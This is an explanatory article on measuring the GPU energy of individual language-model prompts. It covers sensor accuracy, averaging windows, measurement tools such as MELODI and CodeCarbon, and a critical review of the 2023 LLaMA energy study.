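# Measuring the energy of language-model prompts on GPUs: what the studies measured and what they left out

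## What it means to measure the energy of one prompt

Large language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for rendering images that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. When someone sends a model a prompt, one or more GPUs use electricity to process it, usually for several seconds. Researchers have tried to measure that electricity by reading the power sensors built into the GPUs while a model answers test prompts. Their studies cover inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, but not training, the much longer computation that produces the model.

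Figures for the energy of one prompt vary widely. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 models that generate text, images or video. The language models used on average 25 times as much energy to reason through a graduate-level science question as to reply in an ordinary conversation. That is a real difference in energy use, but other differences arise because people count different things under the same name, so the units and terms need some care.

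### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period of time. The unit of power is the watt (W), which equals one joule (J) of energy per second. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* defines a watt-hour (Wh) as the energy of one watt used for one hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so 1 Wh is 3,600 J.

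A GPU that draws 400 W for 3 seconds uses 1,200 J (400 × 3), or about 0.33 Wh (1,200 ÷ 3,600). Three thousand requests that each used this much energy would total one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill.

Plain multiplication works here only because the example holds the power steady. A real GPU's draw jumps about as the work changes, so the energy of a run lasting D seconds is the area under the power curve:

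E = ∫₀ᴰ P(t) dt

Software either reads the power many times during the run, multiplies each reading by the time it covers, and adds up the results, or it reads a running energy counter on the GPU before and after the run and takes the difference.

### One request on one GPU

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three-quarters of an English word. A 300-word prompt is therefore about 400 tokens, and a 150-word answer is about 200.

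The model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers fixed during training and used to predict the next token from the preceding ones. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, fills 26 GB of a GPU's memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses OPT as its worked example and introduces vLLM, the serving software used in several later energy studies. We can use the same model to follow the 400-token prompt.

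The GPU begins with prefill, in which it processes all 400 prompt tokens in one pass. Because they are all available at the start, the GPU can process them in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (a "key" and a "value" vector for each token at each layer) needed to generate every later token. In OPT, each vector has 5,120 two-byte numbers and the model has 40 layers, so one token's entry takes 2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes, or about 800 KB. The whole prompt takes about 320 MB.

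The model then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. This phase is called decode. For every new token, the GPU reads essentially all 26 GB of weights and the whole cache so far from its memory, does a modest amount of arithmetic, and adds another 800 KB to the cache. Over the 199 remaining tokens, it reads roughly 5 terabytes of weights and 80 GB of cache to write 150 words. Memory speed limits decode far more than arithmetic speed does.

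Longer texts need a larger cache, which can fill much of a GPU's memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate that a model built like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs about 40 GiB of cache for a single request with 128,000 tokens of context, or about half the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

### Many requests at once

Fetching 26 GB to produce one token is a poor use of a GPU, and operators avoid it by processing several requests together. The number of requests in such a group is the batch size. All of them use the same weights, so one fetch serves the whole batch, but each has its own text and hence its own cache. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, write the data that the GPU must read per output token as

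M ÷ B + K × L

where M is the size of the weights, B the batch size, K the cache entry for one token and L the average number of tokens already in the history. For the OPT request, L is about 500. Alone on the GPU, the request needs 26 + 0.4 = 26.4 GB per token. In a batch of 16 similar requests it needs 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 GB. Energy does not fall in quite the same proportion, and the equation that Niu and colleagues fit to their measurements has further terms for elapsed time and for a fixed overhead per token.

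Requests also arrive at different times and produce outputs of different lengths, so most current servers use continuous batching. After every decode step, the server removes finished requests from the batch and adds waiting ones. The OPT request might start out sharing the GPU with three others and end up sharing it with twenty.

A GPU's sensor gives one reading for the whole GPU. Nothing in the hardware separates one user's share from another's, and a better sensor would not change that, so the energy of one prompt on a shared GPU has to be assigned by a rule. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) run batches of identical requests and divide the energy by the number of requests, which is reasonable because the requests are identical. Chung and colleagues use realistic, mixed requests. They wait until the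 server is running at a steady load, divide the energy by the number of tokens generated, and multiply by the length of each response. This rule assigns the same energy to two responses of equal length, even if one of them followed a prompt ten times as long.

### Models too large for one GPU

Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 780 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, according to *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An H100, one of NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, commonly has 80 GB, so a machine with eight of them has 640 GB, which is too little for the weights alone. Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes spreading the model over 16 GPUs in two machines. The GPUs within each machine split the work of every layer, and the two machines handle different layers.

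When a model runs on 16 GPUs, all of them draw power while it processes a prompt, including those waiting for data from the others. The energy of the prompt is the total across all 16, and measuring one GPU would capture only a fraction of it.

### Energy per second, per token and per response

*From Words to Watts* (Samsi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of Meta's LLaMA models, divided the total GPU energy of a run in three ways. Dividing by the run time gives energy per second, which is average power in watts. Dividing by the number of output tokens gives energy per token, and dividing by the number of answers gives energy per response. Energy per token therefore equals average power divided by tokens per second, and energy per response equals energy per token multiplied by the average answer length in tokens.

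People mix them up all the same, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Take two invented systems, each answering one request at a time:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per second (power) | 300 W | 600 W |
| Speed | 50 tokens/s | 150 tokens/s |
| Energy per token | 6 J | 4 J |
| Typical answer | 200 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Energy per response | 1,200 J (0.33 Wh) | 2,400 J (0.67 Wh) |

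System A draws less power than System B. B uses less energy per token, but A uses less per response because B's answers are three times as long. If B's operator cut its answers to 200 tokens, each would use 800 J. B would then use less energy per response than A, while still drawing twice the power.

Measurements show the same reversals. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an H200, a variant of the H100 with more memory, in batches of 16 requests with about 4,000 tokens of context each. When they lengthened the answers from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J, but energy per response rose from about 74 J to about 370 J. Nearly all of the 7.46 J came from a fixed amount of energy, mostly used to process the long prompt, divided among only ten answer tokens.

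Power draw can also be a misleading guide to energy use. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model drew about 559 W in runs that stopped after one output token, which are almost pure prefill, and about 273 W in runs that produced 128 tokens. Decode draws less power but uses most of the energy because it lasts longer. For batches of 16, increasing the output from one token to 512 raised the total energy from 1,028 J to 11,455 J.

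Many researchers prefer to report energy per token. *WattGPU* (2026), which predicts the power draw and speed of models on GPUs that nobody has yet tested, gives the usual reason: per-token figures do not depend on the length of the prompt or the response, so they allow comparison across mixed workloads. That is only roughly true. Chung and colleagues metered one model, Qwen 3 32B, on two tasks, each at the largest batch size that it allowed:

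| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 GPU | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

Long answers need more cache, which leaves room for fewer requests in the batch and raises the energy used per token. Multiplying the conversational figure of 0.151 J per token by 7,035 tokens gives about 1,060 J, less than half of what the problem-solving answers used. Energy per response is the relevant measure for one prompt, but it is hard to interpret without the length of the answer.

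### Open-weight and hosted models

All of these measurements come from open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. Samsi and colleagues could meter LLaMA on a university supercomputer because Meta had released its weights. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) describes measurements on consumer hardware. NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, read the GPU's power twice a second. The energy per token was the average power multiplied by the duration of the call, divided by the number of output tokens.

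A tool like nvidia-smi has to run on the machine that holds the GPU. Users of a hosted model have no access to that machine, because they reach the model only through the provider's app or programming interface (API). The usage fields that OpenAI describes for its API give only token counts for the input, the output and the total. The output count includes the hidden "reasoning" tokens that some models generate before the visible answer, so the length of that answer is a poor guide to how much computation the model did. A customer can time the reply, but that time includes network delay and any wait in a queue, and calculating the energy would also require knowing the power. Customers also don't normally learn how many GPUs handled their request or how many other requests shared them.

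Providers can meter their own machines, and Google has published an energy figure for its AI service. Chung and colleagues point out that the figure rests on internal systems, which limits how far anyone can generalise from it. Outsiders have to estimate the energy a company's service uses, even when the model is open-weight. They can download a copy and meter it, but the result describes that copy on their own machine, with their own batch size.

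### From the sensor to a published figure

Producing a published figure such as "0.3 Wh per prompt" can take as many as five steps. The first is reading the GPU's power sensor, which has errors of its own. The second is summing the power over time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, sampled the power of an A100, the generation before the H100, every 100 milliseconds. They subtracted the GPU's idle power, added up the rest, and got about 440 J (0.12 Wh) for 256 tokens of output. The total would have been higher if they had included idle power, as Vellaisamy and colleagues do.

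Researchers must then assign a share of the batch's energy to each prompt, using one of the rules for dividing it. To get the total electricity use, they must also add the energy used by the rest of the server and the building, often by multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy to that of its computing equipment.

The last step is to apply the result to systems that nobody metered, but even a modest difference in hardware changes energy use. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the same three Llama models on two GPUs of the same generation, an H100 and an H200. The H200 used 16 to 39 percent less energy per token, depending on the model and the shape of the request.

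## How a GPU power reading becomes an energy figure

A plug-in GPU draws current through cables from the power supply and through the slot that holds it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several NVIDIA cards apart to find out how they measure that current. In an RTX 2060 Super, the current passes through 5-milliohm resistors, called shunts, and a monitoring chip reads the small voltage across each one. Dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. If 20 amperes flow through a shunt on a 12-volt supply, the voltage across the shunt is 0.1 volts and the power is 240 watts. The oldest cards and some cheap ones lack these parts and can at best estimate their power from how busy the GPU is.

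No resistor has exactly its nominal value. If the shunt's resistance in this example were 5 percent above nominal, the voltage across it would be 0.105 V and the reading would be 252 W. Because the error is a fixed percentage, it grows in watts as the GPU draws more power.

### The sensor's own error

Yang and colleagues checked the built-in power readings against a separate meter wired between the power supply and the GPU and logged 5,000 times a second. They did this for the cards they had on hand, about 20 of the more than 70 in the study. On an RTX 3090, they held the load steady at seven levels from idle to full power. The nvidia-smi readings fell on an almost perfect straight line when plotted against the meter's, but the line's slope was not 1. A resistor whose value was slightly off would produce this kind of error.

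Most of the cards' power readings were within 5 percent of the meter's. NVIDIA's documentation at the time gave the accuracy as ±5 W, but 5 percent of the 700 W that an H100 can draw is 35 W. The meter is rated to 0.5 A and 0.1 V, which comes to about 2 percent at the RTX 3090's limit of 420 W, so the meter may account for part of the difference. The 5 percent figure has since become standard, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) attributes it to NVIDIA's documentation.

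This kind of error has little effect on comparisons of two models on the same card. It matters more in comparisons between cards, because one may read 5 percent high and the other 5 percent low, so their readings would differ by about 10 percent even if they drew the same power.

### What one reading covers

The power reading that software receives is an average over a period called the averaging window. The card updates this reading at a fixed interval called the update period. The user cannot control the length of either.

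Programs can get these readings through NVML, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes as a C library for monitoring and managing GPUs, or through nvidia-smi, which is built on NVML. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects them across many machines. None of these tools can recover detail lost when the card averages its readings.

NVIDIA documents the averaging windows poorly, so Yang and colleagues inferred them by experiment. They wrote a program that switches the GPU between high and low power in a square wave with a cycle of about 100 milliseconds, the update period of most recent cards. On an RTX 3090, the reading stayed flat, halfway between high and low, so each reading had to be an average over the whole cycle. On an A100, the reading swung up and down, so the window had to be shorter than the update period. They simulated windows of different lengths until the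 output matched the A100's readings, and estimated its window at 25 milliseconds.

| GPU and reading | Update period | Averaging window |
|---|---|---|
| P100 and V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| RTX 2080 Ti and others of its generation | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, default | 100 ms | 1 s |
| RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, "instant" option | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1 s |
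| H100, "instant" option | 100 ms | 25 ms |

An A100 measures its power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. In one demonstration, readings for the same short program on an A100 ranged from 80 W to 200 W, depending on when the 25-millisecond measurements occurred.

Yang and colleagues give the same 25 percent for the H100, which clearly applies to its "instant" option. They describe the default one-second figure as a running average of the instant one. If that is right, the default also uses measurements from only a quarter of each second. They tested energy measurement on an RTX 3090 and an A100, so they did not check how much this affects energy measurements on an H100.

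### Polling and adding up

The usual way to calculate energy from a run's power readings is the trapezoidal rule, which assumes that power changes linearly between readings. Suppose three readings taken 0.1 seconds apart are 250, 300 and 280 W. The first interval contributes 27.5 J (275 W × 0.1 s) and the second 29 J, for a total of 56.5 J.

Polling faster than the card updates its power reading adds little information. *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) points out that the extra readings only give overlapping estimates of the same averaged signal. Polling too slowly is worse and can go unnoticed.

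In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained 500 small image-recognition networks on an H100 server and compared energy figures from nvidia-smi with those from a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. Their script was supposed to call nvidia-smi ten times a second. In 39 percent of the passes through the training data, it collected ten readings or fewer, although those passes lasted 11.8 seconds on average and should have produced more than a hundred. The script's figures for energy per pass had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter's. In a smaller follow-up that called NVML directly, the correlation was 0.99.

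Over complete training runs, nvidia-smi also reached a correlation of 0.99, but a constant shortfall does not lower a correlation. The runs used a median of 67 Wh, and the nvidia-smi figures were consistently too low, by a median of 8.3 Wh, or about 12 percent.

### A one-second prompt on each card

If a GPU that idles at 100 W draws a steady 300 W for one second while it answers a prompt, its true energy use is 300 J.

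An A100 produces about ten readings during that second, which together cover 250 milliseconds. Because the power is steady, missing the other 750 milliseconds doesn't affect the result. The main error comes at the start, when the program may keep using the last idle reading for up to 100 milliseconds. This lowers the total by at most 20 J, so the program would calculate between 280 and 300 J.

The H100's default reading also gives ten values, but each is an average over the past second, and at first the GPU was idle for most of that second. The reading therefore rises linearly from 100 W and reaches 300 W only as the answer ends. The area under that line is 200 J, a third less than the 300 J the GPU used. The other 100 J appear in the readings over the next second, as the average falls back to idle, so a program that stops recording at the last token misses them.

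The gaps between the A100's power measurements matter when power changes quickly. If the same GPU alternated between 300 W and 100 W every 50 milliseconds for one second, it would use 200 J, but the measured figure could be 300 J if every measurement window fell in a high phase, or 100 J if every window fell in a low one. The gaps matter less when the GPU decodes one long answer, which draws fairly steady power, than during a brief prefill or on a server that starts and stops between requests.

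### The energy counter

Many NVIDIA cards have a running energy counter, in millijoules, that can be used instead of adding up power readings. Vellaisamy and colleagues use this counter as their main measurement on the H100 and H200 because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse to measure short runs accurately. They also poll the power every 50 milliseconds, but only as a diagnostic.

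The counter moves in steps, so very short runs remain hard to measure. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, had their models generate at least 200 tokens on an A100, which took about two seconds, so that the counter would update several times. They repeated each measurement ten times. *MelT* (2026), a paper on audio processing, instead repeats the computation until the counter has moved by at least 30 steps.

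*MelT* also compares the counter with the older calculation, which multiplies typical power by typical duration. The two agreed to within 1 percent on NVIDIA hardware. This supports the arithmetic, but both figures come from the same board. If both rely on the same shunts, a resistor that is 5 percent off would shift them together, and the comparison would not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings but not the counter, so their results do not show how closely the counter would match an external meter.

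*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre cards have an energy counter but that the workstation and consumer cards common in universities don't. For some newer server cards, the field list in nvidia-smi indicated that there was no counter, and only a direct NVML query revealed it. The paper's software records which method produced each figure and rejects readings of zero, because a counter that returned zero without an error would make any program look efficient. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reads the counters on two NVIDIA Blackwell server cards ten times a second to get a power curve as well as a total.

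### Remedies, and what newer cards changed

For programs that have to rely on power readings, Yang and colleagues propose a routine:

- Run the program at least 32 times in a row, or for at least 5 seconds.
- On cards with gaps, such as the A100, insert eight short pauses between the repetitions, so that the windows fall on different parts of the work.
- Do the whole thing four times, with a random delay before each trial.
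- Throw away the repetitions from the period when the reading was still rising, and shift the remaining readings back in time to match the work they describe.

On an A100 with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, pauses of 25 milliseconds reduced the standard deviation of the results from up to 30 percent to below 5 percent. For the one-second average on the RTX 3090, the first 1.25 seconds are discarded.

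They tested the routine on nine programs, from matrix multiplication to image recognition, and compared it with running each program once and using the unadjusted readings. The routine reduced the average error from 39 percent to 5 percent. The remaining error was close to each card's own steady error, between 4.5 and 5.4 percent. Repetition doesn't remove this steady error, but someone with an external meter can measure it once and correct for it. None of the nine programs was a language model writing text, so the 39 percent is a reason to be cautious about short runs in general, not an estimate of the error in any published per-prompt figure.

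Driver updates have changed the averaging window on some cards more than once. On the RTX 3090 and related cards, the default was a one-second average until early 2023, became a 100-millisecond average in driver version 530, and then went back to one second when NVIDIA added the separate "instant" option. Two research teams using the same card could therefore have measured over different windows without knowing it. The A100's 25-millisecond window stayed the same under every driver tested.

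Power readings were no better on the GH200, which combines a CPU and an H100-class GPU in one package. Its "instant" reading included the CPU's power and covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity. The June 2025 edition of NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists power samples for the whole module separately from those for the GPU.

The one-second average has persisted. In *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) connected a meter that takes 20,000 samples a second to an RTX 4000 Ada and ran a computation of about two seconds. The card's "instant" reading followed the meter reasonably well but missed brief dips, while its one-second average was useless for measuring the computation's energy. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings matched the meter closely, so a built-in sensor need not have this limitation. Vellaisamy and colleagues (2026) still describe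 one-second averaging on the H100 and H200. Slides from DORSAL (2026), a laboratory at Polytechnique Montréal, describe energy reporting on the RTX 5090, a recent NVIDIA consumer card, as not well studied and list short bursts of work among the things still to test.

### MELODI's buffers

Software delays can also cause a measurement to miss energy. *The Price of Prompting* (Husom, Goknil and colleagues, 2024) introduced MELODI, a tool that measures one prompt at a time, using nvidia-smi for the GPU and Scaphandre for the CPU. Nvidia-smi takes a moment to start, so when MELODI launched it together with the prompt, a very short answer could finish before the first reading arrived.

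Their solution was to start the monitoring early and stop it late. They tried several lengths for this monitoring buffer, with 50 runs each, and counted the runs in which the recording caught the whole spike in power, with a stable level before and after:

| Buffer before and after the prompt | Runs that captured the whole spike |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0% |
| 0.4 s | 48% |
| 0.5 s | 100% |
| 1.0 s | 100% |

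A second setting determines which of the recorded readings count towards the prompt. GPU power often stayed high briefly after the answer ended. When MELODI stopped counting at the last token, it captured the full power spike in only 34 percent of runs. Counting for another 0.2 seconds raised that to 88 percent. Counting for another 0.3 seconds raised it to 100 percent but often included idle power as well. Husom and colleagues chose 0.2 seconds and accepted the small loss.

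These percentages describe whether the recording looked complete, but even a complete recording can contain wrong power values. The best buffer also depends on the card. MELODI's later measurements included an RTX A5000 and an RTX A2000. Under most drivers, the default power reading on that generation of cards is a one-second average. If MELODI used that default, the tail on those cards would last one second, and a 0.2-second buffer would cut off most of it. This hardly matters for answers that take half a minute.

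### Four tools, one model

Husom and colleagues also ran a small model, Phi-2, on a laptop with a Quadro RTX 4000 GPU and measured its energy use with MELODI and three other tools. Each tool measured between 467 and 480 prompts. All four ultimately get their GPU readings from NVML.

| Tool | Default polling | GPU energy per token (kWh) | In joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELODI | 10 times a second | 1.22 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.44 |
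| CodeCarbon | every 15 seconds | 2.57 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.93 |
| EnergyMeter | not specified | 2.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 |
| PyJoules | depends on hardware | 2.81 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |

The PyJoules figure of 0.001 J per token is too low to be right. Even at 100 tokens a second, it would mean an average power of 0.1 W, far less than a GPU like this draws when idle. Husom and colleagues note that PyJoules had not been updated since 2021.

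The factor of two between MELODI and the next two tools is harder to explain. Husom and colleagues suggest that MELODI may be more precise, because it polls more often and its results varied less. But they had no external meter on the laptop, so we can't tell which figure was closer to the truth. A tool with consistent results can still be wrong, and short runs tend to produce readings that are too low, as in the one-second example. MELODI may have missed energy at the start and end of each answer, or the other two may have counted idle time between answers. Using nvidia-smi does not explain the gap, since EnergyMeter also uses it and its result was close to CodeCarbon's. A per-token figure from one of these tools might have been twice or half as large if measured with another.

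### CodeCarbon against a meter

CodeCarbon, the most widely used of the four, is a free Python library that researchers add to their own programs. It measures the GPU by polling NVML and the processor by polling Intel's power interface, and it assumes that memory draws 3 W for every 8 GB. It can then scale the total up for the data centre's overhead and convert it to carbon emissions.

Two groups have compared CodeCarbon's figures with an external meter. For *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation with an RTX 4090 into a household energy meter and used a camera and software to read the display. He tested 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, running each language model for 15 minutes. CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20 to 30 percent too low. Much of that gap probably reflects power that CodeCarbon doesn't measure, such as the power used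 by fans and lost in the power supply, so the GPU reading itself was not necessarily off by as much. The simpler method of multiplying running time by a chip's rated power gave figures up to 40 percent too high or too low.

On their H100 server, Kocher and colleagues found a smaller gap of 10.3 percent, with CodeCarbon set to poll every 100 milliseconds instead of every 15 seconds. The gap was small partly by chance. CodeCarbon's rule for memory gave 750 W for memory that drew about 12 W, and this overestimate offset most of the power drawn by the equipment that CodeCarbon leaves out. On a server with less memory, the two errors would not cancel as closely.

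### Long runs and outside meters

Most timing errors happen at the start and end of a run and do not grow with its length. In the H100 example, recording stopped too soon and missed 100 J out of 300. If the answer had taken 30 seconds at the same power, the loss would still have been 100 J, but that would be about 1 percent of the 9,000 J total. Measuring a long output therefore reduces the percentage error, as does running a short prompt many times without a break and dividing the total by the number of runs.

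Repeating a run with varied timing also reduces the error caused by gaps in the A100's power readings. The 25-millisecond windows capture a different part of the work in each run, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. Repeating a run with the same timing may only reproduce the same error. It is best to leave out the first few runs, because the GPU's clock speed and temperature have not settled. Vellaisamy and colleagues do ten warm-up runs before measuring.

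Only a second instrument can expose an error in the sensor itself. A meter at the wall does not depend on NVIDIA's shunts, windows or drivers, and one that adds up energy continuously has no gaps. It also measures the rest of the machine, which has to be subtracted to get the GPU's share. When Kocher and colleagues tried this, the wall reading exceeded the total from their processor, memory and GPU sensors by 783 W when the server was idle and by 941 W under a heavy processor and memory load. They settled on 811 W. The GPU they were studying drew between 146 and 305 W, so the choice of what to subtract could matter more than any error in its sensor. A meter on the GPU's own supply lines, like those of Yang and van der Vlugt, avoids the subtraction, but installing it means opening the machine and rerouting the power that reaches the card through its slot.

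## Energy per response from batch runs: the LLaMA measurements of 2023

When a GPU works through thousands of prompts in one long job, timing errors at the start and end hardly affect the total energy measured. Samsi and colleagues, from MIT, New York University and Northeastern University, measured LLaMA's energy use this way in 2023, the year Meta released it. They believed their study was one of the first to examine the energy of language-model inference at this scale, running one model on up to 32 GPUs. Papers still cite its numbers, although newer models and GPUs have replaced the ones it tested.

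### The cluster and the runs

All the measurements come from one research cluster, the MIT SuperCloud. Most of its GPUs were V100s, NVIDIA's data-centre model from two generations before the H100. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) reports 224 machines, or nodes, with two V100s each. Another four nodes held A100s.

The team tested three sizes of LLaMA, with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. Memory determined the smallest number of GPUs that could run each one:

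| Model | V100s (32 GB each) | A100s (80 GB each) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1 | 1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8 | 4 |

The 65B model would have fit on six V100s, but the team used eight because the model divides more evenly among them. They also split it across 16 and 32 GPUs.

The 2023 LLaMA measurements used 4,096 prompts from each of two public datasets. Alpaca is a collection of 52,000 instructions and questions, and GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school maths problems. Batches for the 65B model contained 64 to 512 prompts. Each run limited answers to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens.

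Each job ran all 4,096 prompts at one batch size. NVIDIA's DCGM software recorded the total energy used by the GPUs on the job's first node. The team multiplied that figure by the number of nodes, then divided it by the number of output tokens or responses.

Suppose the answers in one job average 150 tokens and each token takes 3.5 J. The job generates about 614,000 tokens and uses about 2.2 million joules, or 0.6 kWh. At 300 W, it lasts about two hours. The energy per response is 525 J, but this is an average over 4,096 prompts, so it doesn't show how much energy any one of them used.

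### Results

The A100 ran the 7B model about twice as fast as the V100 and the 13B model about 1.25 times as fast, but it was little faster on the 65B model. It also drew more power in every case, which Samsi and colleagues describe as the trade-off for the extra speed. Higher power doesn't necessarily mean more energy per answer, because a faster GPU finishes each answer sooner.

For the 65B model, total GPU power ranged from about 300 W on eight V100s to about 1 kW on 32. Energy per output token was about 3 to 4 J. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 900 to 1,200 J, or 0.25 to 0.33 Wh, for the GPUs alone. Current figures are far lower. Qwen 3 32B, a model half the size, used 0.15 to 0.31 J per token in the B200 measurements.

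Energy per token and per response generally rose as the team added GPUs. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) found the same pattern on newer hardware, in a test where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered one request at a time. Compared with one GPU, two finished 40 percent sooner but used 29 percent more energy, and four finished 61 percent sooner but used 55 percent more.

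Larger batches made little difference to energy per token on the SuperCloud and sometimes raised it slightly, although they would be expected to lower it. They reduced it only for GSM8K on 16 GPUs with a 512-token limit, and increased it when the limit was 1,024 tokens. The team called the reduction a possible "sweet spot" that needed more experiments.

*Green Prompting* (2025), a later study of how prompts affect energy use, criticises the LLaMA paper for not exploring the reasons behind the patterns it reported. The criticism is fair, though Samsi and colleagues called their analysis preliminary.

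### An output limit is not an answer length

Some later papers credit the study with measurements it does not contain. Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, cites it for the claim that an output token costs about three times as much energy as an input token. Samsi and colleagues report no figure for input tokens. They divided the total energy, including the energy used to process prompts, by the number of output tokens. Johnson also credits them with TokenPowerBench, which Niu and colleagues published two years later.

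The study also did not test the effect of prompt length. The team varied the dataset and the maximum output length, but used the prompts unchanged. Alpaca and GSM8K differ in prompt length, but also in subject and in the answers they call for, so a difference in energy between them cannot be attributed to prompt length.

A model stops generating text when it produces a stop marker or reaches the token limit. Raising the limit therefore lengthens only answers that the lower limit would have cut off. An answer that ends after 120 tokens is the same length whether the limit is 256 or 1,024.

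When the team doubled the limit on answer length from 512 to 1,024 tokens, neither energy per token nor energy per response changed clearly. The average answer length therefore cannot have changed much either, which suggests that few answers ran past 512 tokens. If most answers had run to the limit, energy per response would have roughly doubled.

Samsi and colleagues conclude that the maximum length has a negligible effect on energy, but this does not mean that long answers use no more energy than short ones. Wang and colleagues varied the actual lengths and found that energy rose almost linearly with output length.

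### The power-cap test

Operators can cap the power a GPU draws. When the GPU reaches the cap, its driver lowers the clock speed. The job then takes longer, but it uses less energy if power falls proportionally more than running time rises.

The team had set a cap of 250 W for all their main runs. That is the V100's normal maximum, so it restricted only the A100s, which can draw 300 W. In a separate test they ran the 65B model on four A100s at 250 W and then at two lower caps, using GSM8K prompts in batches of 64. The table gives the changes relative to the 250 W runs:

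| Output limit | Time at 175 W | Energy at 175 W | Time at 150 W | Energy at 150 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | +6.2% | −21.8% | +15.3% | −32.8% |
| 512 tokens | +6.5% | −24.0% | +21.7% | −34.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | +7.4% | −23.9% | +21.7% | −34.6% |

On average, the 175 W cap cut energy by about 23 percent and made the runs about 7 percent longer. The 150 W cap saved roughly a third of the energy but added almost a fifth to the running time.

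This was a small test of one model at one batch size, and Samsi and colleagues warn that a single cap may not suit every workload. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, still repeats their percentages. It also cites a different reference for savings of 22 to 24 percent on LLaMA 65B with a slowdown of 5 to 8 percent. Those numbers are so close to the 175 W results that the review may be counting one experiment twice.

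A power cap often has little effect on newer GPUs. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, which can draw 700 W. For single requests, and for batches with outputs of up to about 1,000 tokens, the GPU drew at most 292 W, and caps between 280 and 700 W changed its speed by less than 3 percent. Fixing the GPU's clock at a lower speed saved up to 32 percent of decode energy. Caps took effect only when large batches produced long outputs, where a 280 W cap slowed some models by up to 44 percent.

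Setting a power cap too low can also increase energy use. In the Blackwell measurements from *Where Does the Energy Go?*, lowering the cap from 400 to 300 W slowed a single reasoning request to less than a third of its former speed and raised whole-system energy per token to 2.5 times its former value. With four requests arriving per second, the system used slightly less energy per token at 300 W than at 400 W.

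The MIT group later capped GPUs across the SuperCloud at 60 percent of their maximum power. Zhao and colleagues found that capped jobs drew less power and ran cooler. They warned that users who notice slower jobs may submit more of them, which could cancel the saving.

### Eight busy GPUs on 300 watts

The power figures for the 65B model look too low. Dividing 300 W by eight V100s gives 37.5 W each, and dividing 1 kW by 32 gives about 31 W. Both are less than a sixth of the 250 W that each GPU was allowed to draw. The paper does not discuss these per-GPU figures, which are calculated here from its totals.

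Other data from the same cluster suggest that a V100 drawing 37.5 W is nearly idle. In Zhao and colleagues' records of 123,204 GPU jobs, the average draw was 70 W and the median 54 W. Only a quarter of the jobs averaged less than about 34 W. Many of these jobs barely used their GPUs, since average utilisation was 32 percent. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a V100 on this cluster draws 40 W when it has no job.

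Language models often run well below a GPU's maximum power. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that estimates assuming maximum power throughout were up to 4.1 times too high compared with measured energy. For the eight V100s, such an estimate would be 6.7 times too high. A sensor error of around 5 percent could not explain a gap of that size.

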